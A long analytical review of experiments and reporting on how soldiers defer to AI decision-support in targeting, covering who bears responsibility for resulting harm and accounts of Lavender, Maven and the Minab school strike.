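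Because half of the people in the clips were armed, accuracy with correct labels minus accuracy with wrong ones gives the average effect of the advice. The effect was 2.7 percentage points in the clear clips and −2.8 in the blurred ones. Combining the two rounds and treating every decision as independent gives an estimate of just under 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 7.5. This rules out deference on anything like the scale of the overtrust experiments, where people reversed most of the judgements that a robot disputed, but not an effect of 5 points, which could matter to an army that makes thousands of such decisions.

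In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use the same data to question whether soldiers will pay attention to AI. Both optimists who expect AI to prevent mistakes and pessimists who expect it to make soldiers careless assume that they will. The Australian cadets may have given the labels no weight. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust what they see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar machine.

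The result is a counterexample to the claim that advice always influences decisions. But the cadets showed good judgement in ignoring the labels. They saw about as many wrong labels as correct ones, so a label was hardly more informative than a coin toss, and the researchers had told them beforehand that labels could be wrong. It would be more worrying if cadets ignored a system that was right 95% of the time, which this experiment did not test. The researchers suggest using labels that are 80% reliable in future work.

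The software's poor reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot's advice in the overtrust experiments was no more reliable, also came with a warning, and still changed people's minds. But those participants could check the advice only against their memory, while the Australian cadets could watch the person while reading the label, which let them catch some of the software's errors.

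Whether people change their decisions on machine advice may depend more on their confidence than on how well they can see. In the blurred clips, the cadets could barely tell a camera from a rifle, yet most remained confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. People in the overtrust experiments were more likely to change their judgement when they were unsure of it. A "camera" label may therefore have little effect on a cadet who is certain he sees a rifle.

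However, the blurred round is weak evidence on this point. It had half as many participants as the first round, and they were different cadets. A third of them had taken the academy's military ethics course, compared with 57% in the first round. Nearly half were second-year students, while the first round had none. Differences between the rounds could therefore come from the cadets as well as the blurring.

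### Too many shots

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that, in clear clips, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. They interpret this as hesitation to shoot. Their own model shows the opposite, with cadets shooting almost everyone who had a rifle or gun and most of the people who had cameras.

The percentages make sense if they describe what the cadets did: 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct, and 68.9% of shots were. The caption of the relevant chart supports this reading. Let *h* be the share of decisions to hold fire. Overall accuracy was 77.6%, so

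0.961*h* + 0.689(1 − *h*) = 0.776,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.32. The cadets therefore fired in about 68% of the clear clips, although only half called for it. The same calculation gives an attack rate of about 72% for the blurred clips. Around three in ten shots in the clear clips, and nearly four in ten in the blurred ones, hit an unarmed person.

Those numbers should not be used to predict how often gunners would shoot photographers, because one oddly shaped camera accounts for most of the errors. Some cadets may also have fired before they could see the object, since the person took it out only in the last part of the clip. Even so, these data do not support the paper's advice that AI systems should allow for soldiers' reluctance to shoot.

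The experiment also provides little evidence about how much weight cadets gave to signs that someone was a civilian. The clips did not vary in whether bystanders were present, so clothing is the nearest substitute. Its weight was small in the clear clips (−0.27, standard error 0.15) and close to zero in the blurred ones, but these weights come from a model of whether cadets decided correctly, not whether they fired. If cadets were less willing to shoot people in civilian clothes, they would correctly spare more people with cameras but also fail to shoot more people with rifles, and the two effects on accuracy could cancel out. The researchers could detect that reluctance by using the same clicks to model whether cadets fired.

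The result for gender has the same problem. Cadets made more correct decisions when the person was a man (one passage in the paper mistakenly states the opposite), but the model does not show whether they were more inclined to shoot men.

### What the cadets wrote about the labels

After each clip, cadets said how the labels had affected their decision. When the clips were clear and the labels correct, 51.8% reported no effect, 29.1% a positive effect and 19.1% a negative effect. When the clips were blurred, 37.7% said correct labels had a positive effect, and 45.2% said wrong labels had a negative effect. Most cadets in the blurred round thought the labels had influenced them, but their accuracy barely depended on whether the labels were correct.

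These findings are compatible, because a wrong label can distract a gunner, or make him look twice, without changing what he does. He may also call a label helpful because it agreed with him. The complaints about correct labels probably came partly from cadets who had mistaken the camera for a rifle and so thought the software was wrong.

In the open-ended questionnaire at the end, many cadets wrote that they stopped trusting the AI after they noticed its first error. A cadet who wrongly believes he has caught an error may therefore ignore the AI for the rest of the session, even though it was right that time. The researchers did not report whether labels had more influence in the first clips than in later ones, which would help to test the cadets' account.

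The written answers also suggest that features of the task made the labels easy to ignore. Cadets found the 20-second clips slow and felt no urgency. The same actors kept reappearing, and enemies acted with obvious hostility. Some cadets wrote that they watched body language and movement, which they thought a machine would struggle to interpret. A gunner watching several people move on a dark screen would have less opportunity to do that.

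### Three months with a robot or a human adviser

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave cadets much longer to get used to an adviser. The 62 American military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation for three months as part of a strategic studies course. The adviser helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot adviser and 21 to a human one.

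After the final simulation, the cadets faced a written dilemma about a war between unnamed countries. They had to choose how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians:

| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
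| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

Cadets first chose alone. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and they chose a third time.

The first recommendation led 30 cadets (48%) to change their answers, and the median choice moved from option 2 to option 3. Of those 30, 28 changed their answers again after the second recommendation. Everyone who changed their answer after the second recommendation, including a few who had ignored the first, switched to an option with fewer civilian deaths.

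Fourteen of the 30 cadets ended with an answer different from their original one, and Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice had a lasting effect on nearly half of them. But only one cadet in the whole study finished with a choice that favoured fewer total deaths more than their first choice did, so at least 13 of the 14 must have ended up more protective of civilians than when they started. The first recommendation had almost no lasting effect, and the final answers mostly reflect the second.

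It is also hard to tell how much of the change was deference. Cadets who had to answer again immediately after receiving a recommendation may have suspected that the researchers expected a different answer. The study had no group that answered three times without advice. Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, so the second may have had more influence because it came last, agreed with what most cadets already thought, or was better argued.

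The dilemma is also remote from a decision about a particular strike, because it involves millions of deaths and its options omit how the civilians die. The law does not require commanders to minimise total deaths regardless of the mix of soldiers and civilians, so a cadet who rejected option 5 was not necessarily ignoring good advice.

### Robot against human

Of the 41 cadets advised by the robot, 20 (48.8%) changed their first answers, as did 10 of the 21 (47.6%) advised by a human. Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −25 to +27 percentage points. They planned an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, but do not report its result.

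Both groups received the advice as written text, which probably made the robot and the person seem more alike. One cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was. The finding is plausible because West Point cadets also responded similarly to an algorithm and a human analyst, but three months of teamwork may have contributed little to it. A group that received the same text from an unfamiliar adviser would have shown whether familiarity mattered.

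The groups of cadets differed more in their explanations than in their choices. Some in the robot group questioned whether a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets who disagreed with the human adviser criticized him more personally, and one called him an idiot.

In both groups, cadets mostly gave reasons of their own, and explicit statements about just following the adviser never exceeded 8% of responses. After the first recommendation, 29 of the 62 cadets referred to minimising deaths or achieving the mission, and 20 to protecting civilians. After the second, those numbers were 17 and 35. More cadets also wrote that soldiers had accepted the risks of war and civilians had not.

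Tossell and colleagues take this as evidence that the cadets were not obeying the adviser unthinkingly. They may be right, but people who have just changed their minds can usually find a reason, and here the recommendation included one. A cadet who wrote that option 5 had the fewest deaths might have been persuaded by that argument, or might have repeated it to justify following the adviser.

The statistics on these explanations also contain errors. The researchers report a significant fall in mentions of trust in the adviser (p = .008), but the number of cadets mentioning it fell from 11 to 6, and the test they used cannot give that p-value for a net change of five people. Even if five cadets stopped mentioning trust and none started, the p-value would be about .07.

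### The German simulator and the price of realism

Friedrich and Schulte (2023), in *Development of a Concept for Analyzing Moral Decision-Making in High Presence Virtual Environments*, describe a German project's mission simulator for military aviation, which is meant to be more realistic than either experiment and as close to reality as possible. They want to find the division of work between operator and machine that best supports moral decisions about lethal force. Too little help could overload the operator, and too much could cause automation bias or a loss of situation awareness. They plan to use complex, uncertain and changing situations with more than two possible responses.

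Friedrich and Schulte were still developing this concept and report no results on any division of work. Their plan to track operators' eyes could fill a gap in the other studies. A correct click in the Australian task could come from careful inspection or luck, but an eye-tracking recording would show if an operator approved a strike without ever looking at the people beside the target. It would not show what the operator thought about those people, so the researchers would still need to vary the machine's advice and see whether decisions changed.

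The realism of a dilemma can change how people reason about it, even without machine advice. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2021), 107 participants explained their reasoning about the same dilemma on paper and in virtual reality. They referred to abstract principles, and to consequences for themselves such as breaking the law, significantly more often after the paper version. The American cadets may therefore have appealed to principle so often partly because their dilemma was a written questionnaire, even though it followed three months of realistic work.

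Long simulations limit how many people a study can include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between a robot and a human adviser, Tossell and colleagues would have needed nearly 400 cadets with each adviser, each spending three months in the simulation. The survey experiment with Israeli personnel could recruit 2,015 people because each needed only a screen and some spare time. The Australian team needed fewer cadets because it collected 12 decisions from each, but the repetition was one of the things cadets found unrealistic.

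Free-running simulations also give researchers less control, because an operator who fires early creates a different situation from one who waits, so their later decisions are no longer comparable. The Australian clips avoided this problem by ending when the cadet fired. The Belgian drone tasks allowed even more control, because the researchers could set the exact danger to each group of allies, but the tasks showed those allies only as grey squares.

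Researchers could plant a few standard decisions in a long exercise and still keep much of its realism. The American cadets' assistant was already validating targets for them. In some randomly chosen cases, it could have validated a target wrongly or left out nearby civilians, with evidence of the mistake available elsewhere on the screens. Researchers would learn more about strike decisions by seeing whether the cadets caught the mistake in the third month, after many correct validations, than from their answers to a dilemma about millions of deaths.

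## Responsibility for harm when a machine advises

Participants in the Belgian experiments felt less responsible when a machine did more of the work, and slightly less responsible when they had less time to decide. Ratings of how responsible people feel do not show how much they contributed to the outcome, whom others would blame for it, or who would have to answer for it in court.

Suppose an operator approves a strike on the truck at the market because software has labelled its load a rocket launcher. The load turns out to be drainpipes, and five people die. The operator may feel that the software made the decision, and if she approves nearly everything it recommends, she may also have contributed little to the decision. The victims' families may still blame her, her commander or the company that sold the software, and a prosecutor would ask what she and her commander knew at the time.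 How responsible she feels, how much she contributed, whom others blame and who is legally responsible are separate questions, and evidence on one is often weak evidence on the others.

### The human share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, which is what the operator's actions contribute to the outcome. They distinguish this from role responsibility, the duties that someone has assigned to the operator. The operator has added nothing of her own if an observer who knows the machine's output can always predict what she will do, and the decision is entirely hers if the output does not help to predict her actions.

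The model measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. Let *X* be the operator's action and *Y* the machine's output. For a machine that sorts cases into two classes, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define the human share as

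*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the operator's action before anyone sees the machine's output, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

In a simple case, an operator strikes half the time, the machine recommends striking half the time, and she agrees equally often with both kinds of advice. *H*(*X*) is then 1 bit. If she agrees with a share *a* of the recommendations, the human share is

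−*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*).

| Agreement with the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

By this measure, an operator who overrules the machine once in ten cases keeps almost half of the responsibility, and one who overrules it once in a hundred keeps 8%. These figures are shares of uncertainty, so 8% does not mean that the operator made 8% of the decisions or deserves 8% of the blame.

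### Careful operators who agree with the machine

A low score can mean that the operator copies the machine, but it can also mean that both are good at the task. Suppose an operator studies the video before looking at the machine's recommendation, and she and the machine are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in about 98% of cases, so her score is only 0.14. An operator who approves 98% of recommendations without looking at the video gets the same score. Yet if the machine broke down, the first operator would still make the same decisions, while the second would not know what to do.

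The measure also gives odd results at the extremes. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the full score of 1, because the machine's output does not help predict the toss. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because her actions are perfectly predictable from that recommendation.

Douer and Meyer describe the score as the human's *unique* contribution, so it excludes correct judgements that the machine also reached. This makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether adding a person changes what a system does. It is a poor guide to blame, because when two people independently approve the same unlawful strike, neither is less guilty because the other also approved it.

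The strike-minus-hold difference, averaged over right and wrong advice, would be close to 0 points for the careful operator and close to 100 for the one who copies the advice.

The score is also an average over many decisions, and Douer and Meyer acknowledge that it cannot determine how responsible a person was for a single past event. An operator with a score of 0.08 might have killed the five people at the market in one of the rare cases where she overruled the machine.

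### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the model with 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it was a defective or an intact part. Defective parts were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. For half of the students, the overlap was small enough that an ideal inspector working alone would be right 87% of the time. For the other half, the overlap was larger, which lowered that figure to 69%.

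A red or green light showed a machine's assessment of each part. Every student worked with two machines, one that was right 87% of the time and another that was right 69% of the time. After each trial, the program showed them whether they had decided correctly.

The theoretical share in the table is what the model predicts for a perfectly rational person, and the measured share comes from the students' choices. To measure felt responsibility, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had used the machine, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Higher figures mean they thought they had contributed more.

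| Inspector's task | Machine's accuracy | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The measured and felt figures rise and fall roughly as the model predicts. The biggest discrepancy is in the last row, where students with a hard task and a good machine kept almost half of the decision when a rational person would have kept an eighth. Their larger share led to worse decisions than if they had copied the light.

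If a targeting system is better than its operators at telling launchers from drainpipes, giving operators a larger share of the decision could kill more bystanders. Douer and Meyer expect weapon systems to soon outperform people at distinguishing fighters from civilians and at estimating the risk to civilians, but their experiment provides no evidence for this.

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two machines that were equally good at telling the parts apart. One had a much lower threshold for the red light, so it flagged almost 80% of the parts, and only about half of those were defective. The students' measured share of responsibility was 85% with this machine and 43% with the other.

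A targeting system that labelled almost everyone a fighter should have a similar effect, because the operator would learn little from its label and would have to decide for herself. But feedback allowed the students to learn that the red light was often wrong. Participants in the overtrust experiments, who never learned whether they had been right, kept following a robot whose advice was random.

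### How accurately people judge their own contribution

Douer and Meyer conclude that students judged their contribution quite accurately. The correlation between measured and felt responsibility was 0.94, but it was calculated from only six group averages. They also report that in the second experiment the averages for measured and felt responsibility were identical after normalisation. This adds little, because the experiment had only two conditions, and the usual ways of normalising make any two pairs of averages identical if both change in the same direction.

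The felt ratings in this study also concern contribution more than responsibility, but one other question asked whether a person aided by the machine remains responsible for the process. With the better machine, students who had the hard task rated this 4.3 on average, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but the students may have thought that people can remain responsible for a decision they contribute little to.

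How responsible the students felt depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. An army that tells its operators how accurate a system is could therefore make them feel less responsible, even if they check its advice as often as before. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on the machine's performance and on their own contribution.

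### Bringing down a drone over a populated area

Nobody could die in the factory task, whereas Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, asked about moral responsibility for collateral damage. In their main military scenario, a drone carrying a bomb is flying towards a full football stadium. The participant has to bring it down before it arrives, but the crash may kill people in the populated area below.

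The participant chose among three crash sites and knew only how many people were at each one and how likely they were to die. One example offered these options (the expected deaths are the product of the two numbers):

| People at the site | Chance that they die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 83% | 28 |
| 87 | 51% | 44 |
| 92 | 48% | 44 |

The first site has the fewest expected deaths, while the third has the highest chance of no deaths. Neither choice is clearly wrong. Participants had 30 seconds to decide.

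The analysis included 428 members of the public, with an average age of 26. Some faced the bomb scenario, and others chose where a drone should deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Everyone made four decisions with an AI expert and four with a human expert, in random order. For some participants the expert recommended a site, and for the rest the expert chose the site and the participant could veto the choice.

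The two experts gave equally good advice. They favoured the best probability in half of the decisions and the best expected number of deaths or rescues in the other half. They never recommended a clearly bad option, so the experiment could not detect automation bias.

Participants trusted the AI's abilities more than the human expert's (5.66 against 5.15) but trusted the human more morally (5.00 against 4.46). On average, about 121 people marked each moral item, such as "sincere", as not applicable to the AI, compared with about 45 for the human expert. The moral trust scores leave out these answers, so they may miss some of the difference.

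According to the abstract, participants accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's, but this was true only for the last two of the four decisions. Over the four successive decisions, participants rejected the human expert's choice 50%, 49%, 46% and 43% of the time, and the AI's 52%, 55%, 39% and 38% of the time. The average rejection rates were practically the same, at 47% for the human and 46% for the AI.

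The significance tests for these figures are also doubtful. The paper reports p = .454 for the second decision, but a gap of 6 points among 428 people who each faced both experts should give a p-value of about .3 at most on the test the researchers used.

Whether the expert advised or decided had no significant effect on trust or reliance. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that the degree of human control may matter less than people assume, as long as someone remains responsible. But they acknowledge that the difference between the two versions was subtle. In both, the expert's option was the default and participants had to act to change it. Making participants choose a site without a default might have produced a different result.

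### Whom the participants held responsible

After the four decisions with each expert, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible various parties were for the collateral damage. The human expert received an average rating of 4.39 and the AI 2.64. The AI's programmer received 3.69 and its seller 3.81.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that part of the responsibility shifts to the people who made and sold the AI, but they did not ask about anyone behind the human expert, such as the officer who trained or appointed him. Participants might have blamed that officer too, in which case people in the background bear some responsibility whether the expert is a human or a machine. The ratings also did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could blame the seller more without blaming anyone else less.

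Participants considered themselves equally responsible whether the AI or the human expert advised them (p = .94). This is consistent with the Belgian results, because the Belgian experiments had no human adviser, while Tolmeijer's participants always had either an AI or a human one. Perhaps any adviser makes people feel less responsible. An experiment comparing a machine adviser, a human adviser and no adviser could test this. It would have to omit the reminder Tolmeijer and colleagues gave participants that they were ultimately responsible, because that reminder may have kept the ratings similar.

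### How observers assign blame

Tolmeijer's participants rated decisions they had taken part in, while *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews experiments in which people judged harm caused by others. In one, Kneer and Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible. Participants in all three countries held the commander who had sent it at least as responsible as a commander who had sent a human pilot, and those in Germany and the United States held the weapon's commander more responsible.

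But participants blamed a human pilot more than they blamed the commander who had sent a machine that caused the same harm. Oimann and Salatino infer that when a machine replaces the pilot, some of the pilot's responsibility does not pass to the commander. If the machine cannot really bear that responsibility either, nobody does, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

According to Oimann and Salatino, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reply that the human pilot is the wrong standard of comparison. When no person deliberately bombed civilians, nobody has to bear as much blame as a pilot would deserve for doing so. If a machine fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, there may be less blame to assign.

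An autonomous weapon is different from a system that only advises. Studies by Bigman and colleagues and by Shank, DeSanti and colleagues, which Oimann and Salatino cite, are the closest evidence for the case of the operator at the market. They suggest that people blame AI less than humans for moral wrongdoing, and blame people who monitor an AI less than members of all-human teams. These findings are some evidence against the fear that operators will take all the blame, although the reaction might change after a real strike, when the victims have been identified and the public wants someone punished.

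### What command responsibility requires

Command responsibility makes military leaders criminally liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. The rule is part of customary international law, and the statute of the International Criminal Court includes it. Tribunals have interpreted it in different ways, but Oimann and Salatino summarise three general requirements:

- The commander had actual control over the subordinate.
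- The commander knew, or had reason to know, of the subordinate's crimes.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

None of these depends on how responsible the commander feels. Oimann and Salatino illustrate this with Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom an American military commission sentenced to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. The prosecution presented no evidence that he had ordered or known about the atrocities, and he said that disrupted communications had prevented him from controlling his troops. Two justices of the US Supreme Court dissented strongly. The controversy was about his control and knowledge, and whether he felt innocent or guilty would have made no difference.

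People often feel less responsible even when no machine is involved. In experiments by Caspar and colleagues, which Oimann and Salatino describe, one participant ordered another to give a third person painful electric shocks. Intentional binding was weaker in both the person who gave the order and the person who obeyed it than in people who acted on their own decision. Armies still hold commanders responsible for what their subordinates do, partly to ensure that commanders supervise them. Oimann and Salatino argue that the same reason applies when the subordinate is a machine.

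How responsible officers feel may still affect how carefully they check the software, although the experiments have not established this. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department training centre, warns that leaders may treat a machine's output as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and validation procedures can make a killing seem technically authorised, so that no leader regards it as his own decision. The chapter proposes restating the responsibilities of command, which would keep the legal position clear but might not change how responsible an officer feels when using the software.

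### Honest mistakes

Most of the legal debate that Oimann and Salatino discuss concerns autonomous weapons, where lawyers must decide whether a machine can count as a subordinate. A decision-support system avoids this difficulty because a person still approves the strike. If she knowingly approves an unlawful strike, she commits the crime herself, and her commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish it.

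Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator makes an honest mistake. According to the legal writers whom Oimann and Salatino cite, direct criminal liability requires intent or recklessness as well as a causal link. If the operator at the market had good grounds to believe the label "launcher", she has probably committed no war crime. If she committed none, her commander cannot be held liable for a subordinate's crime, even if he knew that the software often mislabelled drainpipes. A prosecutor would have to show that he was reckless himself.

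*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses adapting command responsibility and accessory liability (liability for helping someone else commit a crime) to cases involving AI. Existing doctrine already covers operators who knowingly follow a bad machine, so for advice systems the adaptation would have to deal with commanders who knowingly rely on one.

### Blame without control

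Many critics worry about the opposite failure, in which the law or the public holds an operator responsible for an outcome she could barely influence. Douer and Meyer repeat an example from Horowitz and Scharre, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a weapon each time a light comes on. This might satisfy a rule about human control, because a person approves every shot, but the operator has no information of her own. Douer and Meyer mention the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the moral and legal blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

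*Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument with the drone scenario. The AI recommends crashing the drone in a park because few people are usually there. The supervisor, in a hurry, does not intervene. But a kindergarten is holding its annual garden party in the park, and many children die. Christen and colleagues expect people to blame the supervisor, although he could hardly have second-guessed the AI.

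They also report an experiment that suggests why supervision is difficult. Participants watched the beginning of simulated moon landings and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right 68% of the time when a person was flying and 58% of the time when an AI was. They did not realise that they were worse at predicting the AI. A supervisor who cannot tell when a machine is about to fail will not know when to intervene, even with full authority to do so.

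Christen and colleagues propose that the person decide first and the AI intervene if it detects a mistake. The operator would then have to look at the park before hearing that it was the best site. But deciding first gave participants in the overtrust experiments little protection against a robot's bad advice. The AI would also still count the children only as a small number of people, so it might advise the operator to change a good decision.

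Another response is to hold the people who chose and deployed the system responsible. They decided how accurate it had to be, how much evidence it would display and how many cases each operator had to review. Oimann and Salatino think commanders are responsible for using a machine that might cause harm, but doubt that all responsibility for the harm itself can pass to them. Responsibility for using the machine may be enough in practice, because a commander who gives operators ten seconds per target can foresee that they will miss errors, even if he cannot foresee which people will die.

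This reply also has difficulties. Commanders may know little more about the software than operators do. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out that commanders already have to exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from systems they did not build. Developers, buyers, trainers and commanders may each have contributed a little to the failure, and each can blame the others. Oimann and Salatino add that treating the AI as a subordinate could give superiors a scapegoat and therefore a reason to delegate more to machines.

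Moving responsibility up the chain should not excuse every operator either. Two operators might each approve 99% of recommendations and both score 0.08 in Douer and Meyer's model. An operator who has ten seconds and sees only a label can do little to prevent a mistake, but one with twenty minutes, a live video feed and the authority to refuse could have noticed the children in the park. The score reflects how often the operators agreed with the machine, but blame should also depend on what they could have found out.

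The legal test for a commander's responsibility also includes what he had reason to know. If an army tests a system on the kinds of targets it will face, and records how often operators overrule it and how long they take to decide, its commanders will have that information, and investigators can use the records as evidence of what they knew. Without such records, a commander can more easily claim he had no reason to suspect a problem, and the operator's approval may be the only decision investigators can trace.

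## Targeting systems in use in Gaza and Iran

Armies that use decision-support systems in war publish almost nothing about how often their officers overrule the software or how long those officers take to decide. Most of what is known about the systems used in Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous officers and officials, and from general assurances by the armed forces. By these accounts, people approved the strikes, but some had very little time and some relied on information that nobody had checked. The accounts do not show whether the same people would have decided better without the machine.

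### Lavender and the Gospel

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, gives the most detailed account of human decisions to strike in Gaza. It relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom the magazine identifies only by an initial.

The officers said that Lavender marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the army relied on it almost completely. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises +972's reporting on two related systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and facilities to bomb "almost automatically". Where's Daddy? tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military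 when they return home, often to their families.

In this account, the tracker affects who the bystanders will be, though it does not estimate civilian harm. If it sends an alert when a man gets home, the people in the blast are likely to be his relatives and neighbours.

According to Abraham, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man. Common Dreams quotes another officer from the investigation, B., as saying that verification took a few seconds.

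At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. But the length of the check may have mattered less than what it covered. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972's report that Lavender made errors as much as 10% of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 people if the rate applied to the whole list. Checking a target's sex would catch the women marked by mistake but none of the men, even if the officer spent two minutes on it.

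This is also why the laboratory results on time pressure are not very reassuring. Belgian cadets who had four seconds to decide followed obviously wrong advice no more often than cadets who had longer, but they could see that the advice was wrong. An officer who never opens the intelligence file doesn't have the information she would need to notice an error.

Abraham also reports that the army had a permissive policy on casualties. If that is accurate, the policy came from the army and not from Lavender. An officer who approved a strike on a family home might have been deferring to the software about who the target was and to his superiors about how many bystander deaths were acceptable.

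The Israeli military disputes this account. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it replied that the data is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions. The military has also said that its system only manages intelligence. These statements are partly compatible with what the officers said, because a person who approves a name after looking at it for 20 seconds has formally made the decision. The two sides disagree about whether that review was substantial. The share of Lavender's targets that officers rejected would help to settle this, but neither side's account includes that figure. It is also not publicly known how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many bystanders died in those attacks.

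### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), five people familiar with the matter said both militaries used the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir.

The Pentagon has publicly shown roughly what Maven does. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describes a video in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrates how the software identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said that this used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move the detections between them by hand.

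Accounts differ on how much more than that the software did in Iran. Lyngaas's anonymous sources said tools such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, sifted through the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* instead says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

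An analyst given a "point of interest" still has to decide whether the place is a target at all. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated targets and ranked them by priority, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. In the artillery-pairing experiments, wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy even when the machine only ranked the options and displayed all of them.

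Official statements focus on who makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Both statements could be true whether an officer spends an hour on each target or quickly approves a list of them.

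The pace of the campaign roughly indicates how much time there was for each targeting decision. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave roughly 86 seconds per decision.

That figure is a fragile inference because it assumes that a single team made all the decisions one after another on the day of the strikes. If 100 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had about 2.4 hours per target, and planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before. The calculation shows that one reviewer could not have examined every target, but it does not measure how long anyone spent on them.

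### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. KEYT reported in July that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

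The Pentagon has not published its investigation. In March, an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Investigators sent findings to Central Command in April. In October, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. Most of what follows therefore comes from anonymous officials who described the inquiry.

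The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

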